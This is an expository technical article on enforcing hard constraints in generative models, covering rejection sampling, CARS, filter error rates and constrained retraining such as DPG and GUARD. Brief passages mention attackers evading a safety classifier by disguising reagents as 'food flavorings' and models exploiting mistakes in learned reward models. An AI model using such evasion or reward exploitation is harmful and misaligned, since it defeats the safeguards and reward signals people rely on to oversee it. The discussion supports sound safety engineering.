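# Hard Constraints in Generative Models: Enforcement During Sampling, Filtering, Retraining, and How to Judge Claims of Zero Violations

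## Hard constraints and the distribution a constrained generator should sample from

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of data, such as sentences, images or molecules, to produce new examples of the same kind. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution p over possible outputs, together with a procedure for drawing samples from it. Users often need every sample to satisfy a limit. A chemist has little use for a molecule that no laboratory can make, a database rejects a query that refers to a missing table, and a publisher may refuse any text that a toxicity classifier scores above a set level. The base model is the trained generator before anyone imposes a limit. Imposing one changes the model's distribution, and some ways of changing it are better than others.

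### Two kinds of generator

Most large language models are autoregressive. They build a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is then a product, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models*, write out as

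p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Anyone with access to the model can compute this number exactly. The drawback is that ordinary generation never changes an earlier token.

Diffusion models work on the whole sample at once. During training, a fixed procedure gradually corrupts real data into pure noise, and a neural network learns to undo the corruption. To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network over many steps. Images, weather fields and particle trajectories are continuous data, and the noise is usually Gaussian, meaning small random numbers added to every coordinate. Text and molecules written as strings consist of separate symbols, so discrete diffusion corrupts the symbols instead. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, describe two common ways to do this, replacing tokens with a special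 mask symbol or with random tokens from the vocabulary. Most recent models use masks.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open-weight language model, uses random tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it refines each block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, while an ordinary autoregressive model would need 256. Within a pass, the model draws new tokens independently, so two positions can get tokens that clash. Autoregressive models still dominate, but text diffusion models are now sold commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports on one that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second.

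Halfway through generation, an autoregressive model has finished the first part of the sequence and has none of the rest, while a diffusion model has a rough draft of the whole sequence. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) build their method in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* on this property of diffusion models, arguing that having the full sequence in view at every step makes it natural to impose rules on it as a whole.

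### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint is a function b(x) that equals 1 if the output x is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The outputs with b(x) = 1 form the feasible set. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, require that b(x) = 1 for every output to which the generator gives positive probability. Some constraints are yes-or-no from the start. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the examples of a database query that must fit the database's schema and a sentence in which no word may exceed five characters.

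Other constraints begin as a score, and a threshold turns the score into a condition. If a classifier assigns each text a toxicity between 0 and 1, then "toxicity at most 0.25" means b(x) = 1 when the score is 0.25 or lower and b(x) = 0 otherwise. In chemistry, the synthetic accessibility score is lower for molecules that are easier to make, and *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) sets the limit at 4. Several conditions can be combined by multiplying them, since b₁(x)·b₂(x) equals 1 only when both factors equal 1.

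A physical law might require some measure of error c(x) to equal exactly zero, but a continuous model will typically satisfy such an equation with probability zero. In practice people accept a tolerance, so even a "hard" constraint on continuous data usually depends on a number that somebody chose. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, count a simulated solution of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem with chaotic behaviour, as feasible when c(x) is at most 0.0004.

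A soft preference makes bad outputs rarer and does not forbid them. The usual version gives each output a reward r(x) and trades the average reward against distance from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution to this trade has the form

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / (normalizing constant),

where β sets how much a departure from the base model costs. The exponential is never zero. Every output the base model could produce therefore remains possible, however low its reward. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, make the same complaint about reward-based steering of diffusion models: it generally gives no guarantee that samples land in the feasible set.

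A requirement on the total probability of success lies between the two. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) requires the model to satisfy the constraint with at least a chosen probability below 1. If that probability is 0.99, the model meets its specification even when one output in a hundred fails. This may be sensible for noisy physics data, but it does not guarantee zero violations.

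### The constrained target

Suppose the limit really is hard. The natural thing to ask for is the base model with the forbidden outputs removed and everything else left alone:

g(x) = p(x) · b(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · b(x), summed over all outputs.

This g is the constrained target. Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that one sample from the base model passes. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For a model that answers prompts, p depends on the prompt, so Z does too.

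The acceptance rate, Z, varies widely. Cardei and colleagues had GPT-2, a small autoregressive model, continue the openings of toxic texts, and 33.2% of its outputs scored above a toxicity threshold of 0.25, so Z was about 0.67, averaged over the prompts. When they required a particular word at a particular position in a sentence, a small masked diffusion model failed 97.5% of the time, so Z was 0.025.

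The case for g as the ideal rests on a measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Now take any distribution q that never violates the constraint. On the feasible set p(x) equals Z·g(x), and substituting this into the formula gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − log Z.

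The second term, −log Z, is the same for every such q. It is the minimum divergence from the base model that the constraint requires, and it grows as acceptable outputs become rarer. The first term measures the additional distortion the method introduces, and it is zero only when q equals g. So among all distributions with no violations, g is the single closest one to the base model. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used this minimization to define the goal of controlled text generation, and Kim and colleagues give the short proof above in nearly the same form.

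The order of the two arguments matters because KL(p‖q) is useless for choosing among constrained generators. Every q that obeys a binding constraint excludes something that p can produce, which makes KL(p‖q) infinite.

g also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. If the base model makes one acceptable sentence a hundred times more likely than another, g keeps exactly that ratio. Kim and colleagues point out that g therefore retains what the model has learned about which acceptable outputs are plausible.

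### A four-output example

In this example, the base model can produce only four texts, and the toxicity limit is 0.25. The table compares the constrained target with a model that always emits text B and with a soft preference that uses the negative toxicity score as its reward and β = 0.16.

| | Toxicity | Base model p | b | Target g | Always B | Soft preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
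| Text B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.652 |
| Text C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.174 |
| Text D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Violation rate | | 50% | | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Average toxicity | | 0.41 | | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| KL divergence from p | | 0 | | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.62 |

Only A breaks the limit, so Z = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5, and each acceptable text doubles in probability. The KL divergence of the constrained distribution from the original is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. C remains three times as likely as D.

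The model that always emits B also has no violations, and its average toxicity is even lower. But it never produces C or D. By the identity above, 0.69 of its 1.20 divergence from the base model is unavoidable, and the other 0.51 is distortion. If the target comes first, as in KL(g‖q), the distortion is infinite, because the target gives C and D positive probability and this model gives them none. Papers use both orders, so a reported distortion is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

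Kim and colleagues mention this kind of single-output model as a trivial way to satisfy the requirement, but it is also a real danger. Korbak and colleagues show that when a language model is trained only to maximize reward, the optimal model produces a single output, or a few outputs tied for the best score. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and code generation. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe warn of a similar problem in diffusion models, where repeatedly moving a sample to the nearest feasible point can pull many different samples to the same few places. They treat violating the constraint and sampling from the wrong distribution as separate failures, and a violation rate measures only the first.

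The soft preference fails differently. It still produces A about once in forty outputs, and it also changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts. C is now barely more likely than D, because the reward keeps rising as toxicity falls, even well below the limit. Replacing the graded reward with b(x) itself would leave the ratios among acceptable texts unchanged, but at β = 0.1 text A would still appear about once in 22,000 outputs.

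### What can be said against the target

The last column shows that, at the same average toxicity of 0.125, the soft preference stays closer to the base model than g does. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds in general. If two versions of a model reach the same average score, one by cutting off everything past a threshold and the other by exponential reweighting, the reweighted one is never further from the original in KL divergence. They also show that when acceptable outputs are rare, samples from the truncated distribution tend to crowd just inside the threshold. Zhou and colleagues want images that illustrate what a component of a vision model responds to, and a weak example does no harm there, so they gain nothing from a cutoff. Where a single violation is unacceptable, a model that sometimes violates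 the limit is not an alternative, however close it stays to the base model. Crowding is still a concern in that case, because a limit of 0.25 does nothing to discourage texts that score 0.24.

The other objection is that g preserves the base model p's errors and biases among acceptable outputs, along with its knowledge. Some users also do not want the base model's variety. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best answer, although they add that the full distribution still helps, for instance in measuring how uncertain the model is. A chemist looking for one excellent drug candidate might likewise prefer a generator that deliberately departs from p. That aim is legitimate, but it needs its own measure of success, because a low violation rate does not show whether the generator achieves it.

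### Where to intervene

Engineers can apply a constraint at three points. Before sampling, they can retrain the model to favour acceptable outputs. This makes violations rarer, but standard fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero. During sampling, they can alter the generation steps, for example by blocking tokens in an autoregressive model or by pushing a diffusion model's intermediate sample toward the feasible set. After sampling, they can check the finished output, discard it if it fails and draw again. If the draws come from the base model, this method samples from g exactly and takes an average of 1/Z draws for each accepted output.

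The three methods can work together. Kim and colleagues first train a model to approximate g, then filter its outputs. Training raises the acceptance rate, and the filter provides the guarantee. Cardei and colleagues instead present enforcement during sampling as a replacement for both filtering and retraining.

### Surrogate, checker and intended property

We have taken b as given so far. In practice, b is whatever a program called the checker computes, and the checker often sits between two other things that are easy to confuse with it.

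Cardei and colleagues' molecule experiment has an intended property, a checker and a surrogate. The intended property is that a laboratory can synthesize the molecule. The checker is an external program that scores the molecule, and the researchers compare that score with a threshold. Such programs are typically black boxes that return a number without showing how a small change in the input would alter it, and a sampler that steers by gradients needs that information. So the researchers trained a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the synthetic accessibility score from RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit. They trained it on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. The surrogate steers the sampling, and the external program then checks the finished molecules.

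Two different errors are possible. The surrogate may not match the checker, so that the sampler steers toward molecules the checker then rejects. This error shows up in the violation rate. The checker may also not match the intended property. A molecule can score well even if every chemist who tries to make it fails, and no violation rate computed with that checker will show the problem. Korbak and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, between choosing a target that does not capture what people want and failing to approximate the chosen target. They also note that a learned reward model is always a proxy, and that a language model optimized against one can exploit its mistakes.

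The surrogate and the checker can also be the same program. For example, a toxicity classifier can supply both the gradients that steer a text and the score that later decides whether it passes. The first kind of error then goes undetected too, because a flaw in the classifier that favors a text during sampling also favors it in the final check.

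## Filtering finished outputs

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is rejection sampling, which leaves the base model unchanged. A program draws complete outputs one at a time, discards each one that fails the checker, and returns the first that passes. This method requires only samples from the model, so it works for both autoregressive and diffusion models, and the checker can be a black box.

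### Why rejection is exact, and what it costs

The loop ends only when an output passes, so no returned output can fail the checker. The returned outputs also follow the constrained target g. In any one round, the program draws and accepts a particular x with probability p(x)·b(x), and it accepts something or other with probability Z. To return x in round k, it must first fail k − 1 times, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up all the rounds gives

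P(return x) = Σₖ (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ · p(x) · b(x) = p(x) · b(x) / Z = g(x).

The number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/Z. Lipkin and colleagues call the method a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning its result is always correct and only its running time is random. They also note that the average running time grows exponentially with KL(g‖p), which equals −log Z.

| Acceptance rate Z | Average draws per accepted output | Draws needed for a 99% chance of success | Chance that 10 draws all fail |
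|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 99% |

The model must generate, on average, 1/Z complete outputs for each one that passes the filter, where Z is the probability that an output satisfies the constraint. That is about 1.4 outputs at Z = 0.7 and 1,000 at Z = 0.001.

Averaging the acceptance rate over prompts understates how many draws the method needs. Suppose half the prompts have Z = 0.99 and the other half have Z = 0.35. The average Z is 0.67, which suggests 1.5 draws per output, but the true average is 1.9 because the hard prompts take most of the draws. Sampling from a retrained model can raise the acceptance rate, but the accepted outputs then generally no longer follow g exactly.

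### When the retries run out

If a prompt has no acceptable answer, the loop never ends. Practical systems therefore need a limit of N draws. All N fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ, and the designer has to decide what the user gets in that case.

One choice is to refuse. This keeps the outputs exact, because an accepted output has distribution g whichever round produced it. But "zero violations" then describes only the prompts that received an answer, so the claim means little without the refusal rate. With Z = 0.1 and ten draws, a system can truthfully report zero violations while leaving about 35% of requests unanswered. If Z varies between prompts, the hardest ones will go unanswered most often.

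A designer who wants every prompt answered can return the best failed attempt when all N fail, for instance the least toxic one. Every such answer breaks the constraint, so the violation rate is exactly (1 − Z)ᴺ, or 35% in the same example. More attempts lower the rate but cannot bring it to zero unless Z = 1.

The third option is to return a fixed default output known to pass. The system then never emits a violation, but its output distribution is a mixture of g and the default, with weight (1 − Z)ᴺ on the default. At Z = 0.001 with ten draws, 99% of outputs are the default, which makes the generator useless despite its zero violation rate.

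Some commercial systems respond differently when a safety filter fires. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes three outcomes. By default, its apps rerun a flagged request on a less capable model and label the answer accordingly. Users who switch this off get a paused conversation and can edit their message and retry. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. Developers calling the model from their own software receive a stop reason unless they have set up a fallback. These checks also cover the request and can halt a reply midway, so they go beyond filtering finished outputs. None of the three outcomes is a fresh draw from the same distribution, because the fallback answer comes from a different generator and an edited prompt has a different p.

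### Rejection and best-of-n

People often confuse rejection sampling with best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of outputs, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The four-text example from the previous section shows the difference. Only text A exceeds the toxicity limit, and the base model produces it half the time. D is the least toxic, followed by B, then C.

| | Target g | Rejection, up to 4 draws, then refuse | Best of 4 by toxicity |
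|---|---|---|---|
| Text A (violates) | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Text B | 60% | 56.3% | 63.6% |
| Text C | 30% | 28.1% | 11.6% |
| Text D | 10% | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

When all four draws are A, rejection refuses and best-of-4 returns A. Among the acceptable texts, rejection keeps the base model's ratios, while best-of-4 makes D more common than C, although the base model produces C three times as often. Increasing n in best-of-n makes violations rarer but also reduces variety. At n = 50, D makes up 92% of the output.

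A program that draws a batch of n candidates can still sample from the right distribution if it picks at random among those that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this rule, where the program abstains if no candidate passes, and notes that many systems submit the top-scored candidate instead.

### Using rejected outputs to avoid repeating mistakes

Plain rejection makes no use of the outputs it discards, so the model can make the same mistake repeatedly. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, CARS, that fixes this for autoregressive models without distorting the distribution. CARS first appeared in October 2025.

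CARS keeps a list of prefixes, or openings of a text, that no continuation can rescue. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out a sequence of tokens. At each node u, the trie holds a number p_u, the probability that the base model, continuing from u, would avoid every opening on the list. When the program adds a bad prefix, it sets that node to zero and subtracts the lost probability from each node above it. In later draws, the probability of token a after prefix u becomes

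P(a | u) · p_ua / p_u,

where p_ua is the value stored for u followed by a. Openings on the list can never come up again, and tokens that often lead to them become rarer in exact proportion.

This stays exact because the program removes only outputs that the filter would have rejected. The remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities, so filtering them still gives g. If the removed outputs had total probability R under the base model, the acceptance rate rises from Z to Z/(1 − R).

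The gain comes from how many invalid strings the program can rule out after one draw. In the paper's running example, valid strings are the digits 0 and 1 joined by plus signs, such as 1+0+1. Suppose the model writes 0++. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would remove only strings that begin with 0++, which hold about 9% of the probability in this example. CARS also checks which other tokens the grammar forbids at each position. No valid string starts with a plus sign or a 2, and none has two digits in a row. Removing all of these invalid strings at once eliminates more than 60% of the probability. CARS can rule out strings in this way even when the draw is valid.

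Parys and colleagues counted how many generations each exact method needed. "First-token" in the table is a reduced version of CARS that blocks only invalid first tokens.

| Task (Llama and Qwen models) | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | First-token | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid XML test files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 893 | 440 |
| 100 valid molecules | 793 | 220 | 765 | 183 |
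| Database queries for 1,034 questions | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,916 | 1,146 |

The XML files were seeds for fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of mutated inputs. The fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of the program's code with seeds from CARS, against about 7,115 with seeds from token masking, which distorts the distribution. The molecules had to belong to one of three chemical classes, and a grammar encoded both the syntax and the required chemical group. RDKit still could not parse about 13% of the CARS molecules, because CARS only guarantees that outputs match the grammar, and the grammar did not perfectly describe valid molecules.

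CARS helps least when errors do not share an opening. If a constraint requires a certain token at position 20, the program can detect a failure only after 19 unconstrained tokens, and each rejection rules out very little probability. In one fuzzing task, with SQL test files and the grammar included in the prompt, no exact method reached 100 valid samples within 2,000 attempts on the Qwen models. CARS is also poorly suited to a toxicity threshold on the whole text. Later words can usually lower the score, so few openings guarantee a violation, and CARS remains exact but avoids few rejections.

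### Filters that make mistakes

So far the checker has defined the constraint, so it could not be wrong. But when people judge a fast filter against a more accurate standard, such as careful human graders or a slower model, the filter can miss violations and block good outputs.

Suppose that 20% of raw outputs violate the constraint, and that the filter catches 95% of violations and passes 98% of good outputs. Out of 1,000 raw outputs, 200 violate and the filter misses 10 of them. Of the 800 good ones, it passes 784. The system releases 794 outputs, and 10 of those violate, which is about 1.3%. In general, if v is the violation rate before filtering, m the share of violations missed and s the share of good outputs passed,

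residual violation rate = v·m / (v·m + (1 − v)·s).

With the same filter, 0.1% of released outputs violate the constraint if the model violates it 2% of the time, and 4.9% do if the model violates it half the time. The safety of the released outputs therefore depends on the model's violation rate as well as the filter's accuracy.

For any one prompt, drawing another output does not lower the residual rate, because each accepted output is equally likely to be bad. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly reports that when language models check solutions to problems with unlimited retries, the share of correct answers converges to the checker's precision, meaning the proportion of accepted answers that are correct.

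Across many prompts, retrying can release a much higher share of violations than filtering once. Suppose the 20% violation rate comes entirely from one prompt in five, on which the model always violates. If the system filters once and drops failures, 1.3% of the outputs it releases are violations. If it retries until something passes, it releases a violation for each of those prompts after about 20 draws on average, and 20% of its outputs are violations. With a limit of ten draws per prompt, the share is 9%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this kind of situation by giving easy and hard tasks different rejection probabilities.

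*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how checker errors affect accuracy on school-level mathematics problems. A small model answered 512 questions 32 times each, and 20.9% of the answers were right. A perfect checker choosing among the 32 answers got 77.2% of questions right. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered the score to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. If all the questions had been equally hard, the 10% error rate would have left about 70% correct. But on nearly a quarter of the questions the model never produced a right answer, so whatever the checker accepted was wrong.

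*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that with up to N attempts, an imperfect filter lowers the success rate by at most N × p compared with a filter that never accepts a wrong answer, where p is the imperfect filter's average probability of accepting one. A few retries are fairly safe if p is low, but a budget of hundreds needs an extremely accurate filter.

### Error rates of safety filters in use

Companies have published some error rates for filters on their own products. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a test of the filter for its video generator. The company collected thousands of adversarial prompts, ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse, and tested the production filter on the resulting videos. Depending on the category, the filter missed between 0.3% and 4.9% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of benign ones. The self-harm category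 had both the lowest rate of missed unsafe videos and the highest rate of wrongly blocked benign ones.

For still images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) distinguishes the output filter from the prompt filter. Adversarial prompts produced 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged 685 of them (22.0%) to violate policy. The output filter alone missed 12.7% of these violating images, and the two filters together missed 3.9%, or 27 images. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of attempts ended safely, but this counts blocked images as safe. At least 1.1% of the images that would have reached a user violated policy. The true share is higher if the filters also blocked some harmless images, but the card does not report whether they did.

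The same card covers a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. In this mode, the filters missed 12.5% of violations, three times the share in the standard mode. But 99.2% of attempts still ended safely, because the model produced violating images in only 6.7% of them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that two newer models still showed an unsafe image on 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts. The rate was highest, around 3%, for prompts about wrongdoing. It was zero for extremism, though the percentages suggest that category had only about 39 prompts.

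Adversarial tests reveal little about how often a filter obstructs ordinary users, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of live traffic. The first version of the system had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The newer one judges a reply together with the request that prompted it, because attackers had learned to make the reply look innocent by itself, for example by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

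Adding an output filter after a prompt filter may gain little. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sent only the uncertain cases, 79 of 970 requests, to a second check on the model's answer. This reduced answered harmful prompts from 47 to 40 out of 720, but increased unanswered safe prompts from 4 to 10 out of 250. Some of the 40 answers may have been harmless, since the second check was designed to let through replies that scored low for harm.

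A filter's strictness is partly a commercial decision. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, knowing it would block legitimate work, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to let more benign uses through.

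## Retraining the model to obey a constraint

Filtering takes a lot of computation when few outputs pass. Retraining changes the model's weights to produce a new model, a′, whose outputs pass more often. This moves most of the computation to a single training run. If a′ matched the constrained target g exactly, filtering would be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient model can match g exactly for every constraint, and work out how much a good approximation helps.

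### Ways to train a constraint in

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on filtered samples. Engineers draw many outputs from the base model, discard those that fail the checker, and train the model to predict the rest. The surviving outputs are samples from g, so training minimizes −Σ g(x) · log a′(x), which differs from KL(g‖a′) only by a constant.

The method's weakness is that it can yield too little training data. At an acceptance rate of 0.0023, 800,000 draws leave only about 1,840 texts to train on. Kim and colleagues also expect the model to learn prohibitions slowly. If a text must never contain the word "bad", the model trains only on texts without that word and never sees an example marked as wrong.

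Reinforcement learning uses the checker's result as a reward. The model generates outputs, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the base model. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system whose reward comes from a program that checks whether output fits a required JSON format. The paper also notes that comparing valid with invalid outputs teaches the model little when nearly all its samples are invalid.

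Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. People often choose the better answer, but a checker can do it if one answer passes and the other fails.

In Korbak and colleagues' formula from the first section, the best possible result of reward training with a KL penalty is the base model reweighted by exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is b(x), this result approaches g as β shrinks. But at β = 0 the penalty disappears, and a model that repeats a single acceptable output earns the full reward.

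Distributional policy gradient, or DPG, aims at g directly. It draws outputs from the current a′ and pushes up the log-probability of each one in proportion to

g(x) / a′(x) = p(x) · b(x) / (Z · a′(x)).

DPG gives outputs that fail a weight of zero, and gives outputs that pass a larger weight if a′ produces them too rarely. In the four-text example, g gives texts B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a partly trained model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, DPG gives B and D a weight of 1. It gives C a weight of 3 because the model produces C only a third as often as it should, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would treat B, C and D alike.

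On average, these updates follow the gradient that reduces KL(g‖a′). The algorithm does not need to know Z beforehand because it can estimate Z from its own samples. As a′ improves, more samples pass and each batch carries more information, whereas filtered fine-tuning keeps drawing from the unimproved base model. DPG still starts as slowly as filtered fine-tuning, so Kim and colleagues use a warm start. They prompt the model to meet the constraint, fine-tune it on the outputs that pass, and then run DPG.

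Minimizing the divergence in the other order, KL(a′‖g), would not work here. This divergence is infinite whenever a′ gives a forbidden output positive probability, and a model trained in any of these ways always does.

### Why training never reaches zero

At each step, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

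P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training can push a forbidden token's score very low, but the token's probability stays positive because it is computed with an exponential, which is never zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any output that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Kim and colleagues point out that this holds for every method that relies on fine-tuning alone, including two widely used algorithms, PPO for reinforcement learning and DPO for preference training.

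Even a tiny remaining probability can produce many violations across a large number of texts. If a forbidden word has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each position, about one 500-token text in 2,000 will contain it. A service that generates a million such texts will produce roughly 500 with the forbidden word.

In practice, a computer may round a very small probability to zero, and many samplers discard all but the most likely tokens. Both happen regardless of the constraint, so the sampler can still pick a forbidden token wherever the model ranks it high enough.

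### A target that no efficient model can match

Blocking forbidden tokens during generation produces true zeros, but if P differs from NP, an efficient model cannot always combine those zeros with the right probabilities everywhere else (Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues). That P differs from NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find. Specifically, the theorem states that, under this assumption, there is an efficient base model and an efficient checker for which no efficient autoregressive model has the distribution g. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, as is true of ordinary language models.

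The proof uses a base model that writes logic puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution. One text might contain the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

and then the values 1, 1, 0 for the three variables. The checker substitutes the values, finds that the formula is true, and accepts. With the values 0, 1, 0 the first bracket is false, so the checker rejects. The target g therefore includes every puzzle that has a solution and no puzzle that lacks one.

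If an efficient a′ matched g, we could take any puzzle and multiply the probabilities that a′ gives to each of its tokens in turn. The product would be positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it has none, so this would be a fast test of whether the puzzle is solvable. The puzzles are instances of 3SAT, a problem so general that a fast test for it would make P equal to NP.

The argument assumes only that a′ computes its probabilities quickly. It doesn't depend on the softmax, so it also covers models that can assign a probability of exactly zero.

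Some constraints are out of reach because of the theorem, but many useful ones are not. If every text must begin with a certain phrase, the program can supply the phrase and let the model continue, which gives exactly g. For a rule such as "the text must contain the word *good*", Kim and colleagues have no impossibility proof, but they know of no method that works for neural language models and doubt that one exists.

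Rejection sampling samples from g exactly, even in the puzzle example. This does not contradict the theorem, because rejection sampling has no fixed limit on its running time and may need an enormous number of draws when correct solutions are rare.

### What a close approximation buys

Since a′ cannot guarantee the constraint, Kim and colleagues put a filter behind it and call the combination GUARD. The program draws from a′ until an output passes. Call the resulting distribution g′, and let Z′ be the acceptance rate of a′. Theorem 2 states that

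KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log Z′.

This is the identity from the first section, with a′ in place of the base model and g as the distribution that never violates the constraint.

DPG and filtered fine-tuning minimize the left side. On the right, KL(g‖g′) is the distortion left after filtering, and −log Z′ measures how many draws the filter rejects. Neither term can be negative, so one training objective limits both.

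Suppose training brings KL(g‖a′) down to 1.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). The theorem then guarantees an acceptance rate of at least exp(−1.2), or about 0.30. If the measured rate is 0.4, then −log 0.4 is about 0.92, and the remaining distortion is 1.2 − 0.92, or about 0.28 nats. At that rate, each accepted output takes 2.5 draws on average.

Filtering the base model leaves no distortion, so KL(g‖p) reflects only rejected draws. Retraining makes sampling faster but loses some accuracy, because the filter removes violations without correcting the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass. In the partly trained four-text model above, the filter removes A, but C makes up only 12.5% of the accepted outputs instead of the correct 30%.

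### The GUARD experiments

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two constraints that the base model rarely meets. In the first test, Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". In the second, a GPT-2 model trained on short stories received two gloomy opening sentences and had to finish the story with a last sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positive emotion.

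The table compares the target with two ways of raising the acceptance rate before filtering: training with warm-start DPG and asking for the constraint in the prompt. The overlap rows show a standard measure of how many four-word sequences the outputs share, so a higher number means less variety.

| | Contains "amazing" | Positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
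| Acceptance rate after training | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws per output, before and after | 435 → 2.4 | 200 → 3.3 |
| Overlap, target g | 0.057 | 0.458 |
| Overlap, trained model plus filter | 0.067 | 0.469 |
| Overlap, prompted model plus filter | 0.193 | 0.621 |

Without its filter, the trained model would still break the "amazing" rule 58% of the time and the positive-ending rule 69% of the time. Training makes generation about 180 times faster in the first task and 60 times faster in the second.

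Prompting also raised the acceptance rate and required no training, but it changed what the model wrote. The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the start of generic sentences, while in samples from the target the word appeared fairly evenly throughout. The prompted stories abruptly turned cheerful. All of these outputs passed the filter, so the violation rate was zero in both cases.

In the "amazing" task, the distortion left after DPG and filtering was 0.633 nats. For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a crude sampler that lets the base model write freely and, if "amazing" has not appeared by the 29th token, forces it as the 30th. This sampler also always includes the word, but its distortion is 6.06 nats. That is almost exactly −log 0.0023, because a text that contains "amazing" naturally keeps its original probability, which is 435 times too low. Nearly all the output consists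 of sentences with the word added at the end.

These results have two limitations. The story experiment used only the five openings that the classifier had scored as least positive. Measuring the distortion required samples from g, which the researchers got by drawing about a million outputs from the base model and keeping the 2,300 or 5,000 that passed. Nobody could make that measurement for a constraint that only one output in a billion satisfies.

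Training also takes many draws. In the main comparison on the "amazing" task, each method could use 800,000. Plain rejection would have turned the same draws into about 1,840 texts with no distortion, so a user who needs only a thousand texts has no reason to retrain. Kim and colleagues also tried a sampling method that would eventually remove the remaining distortion, but it converged too slowly to be practical.

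### Training with a grammar mask in place

GUARD trains the model first and enforces the constraint afterwards. *GrammarRL*, from September 2026, enforces the constraint during training as well. Its constraints are formal grammars, enforced by token masking, in which the program assigns zero probability at each step to every token that would make a valid output impossible. The mask guarantees validity even before training, so Tuccio and colleagues train the model to improve the quality of its valid outputs.

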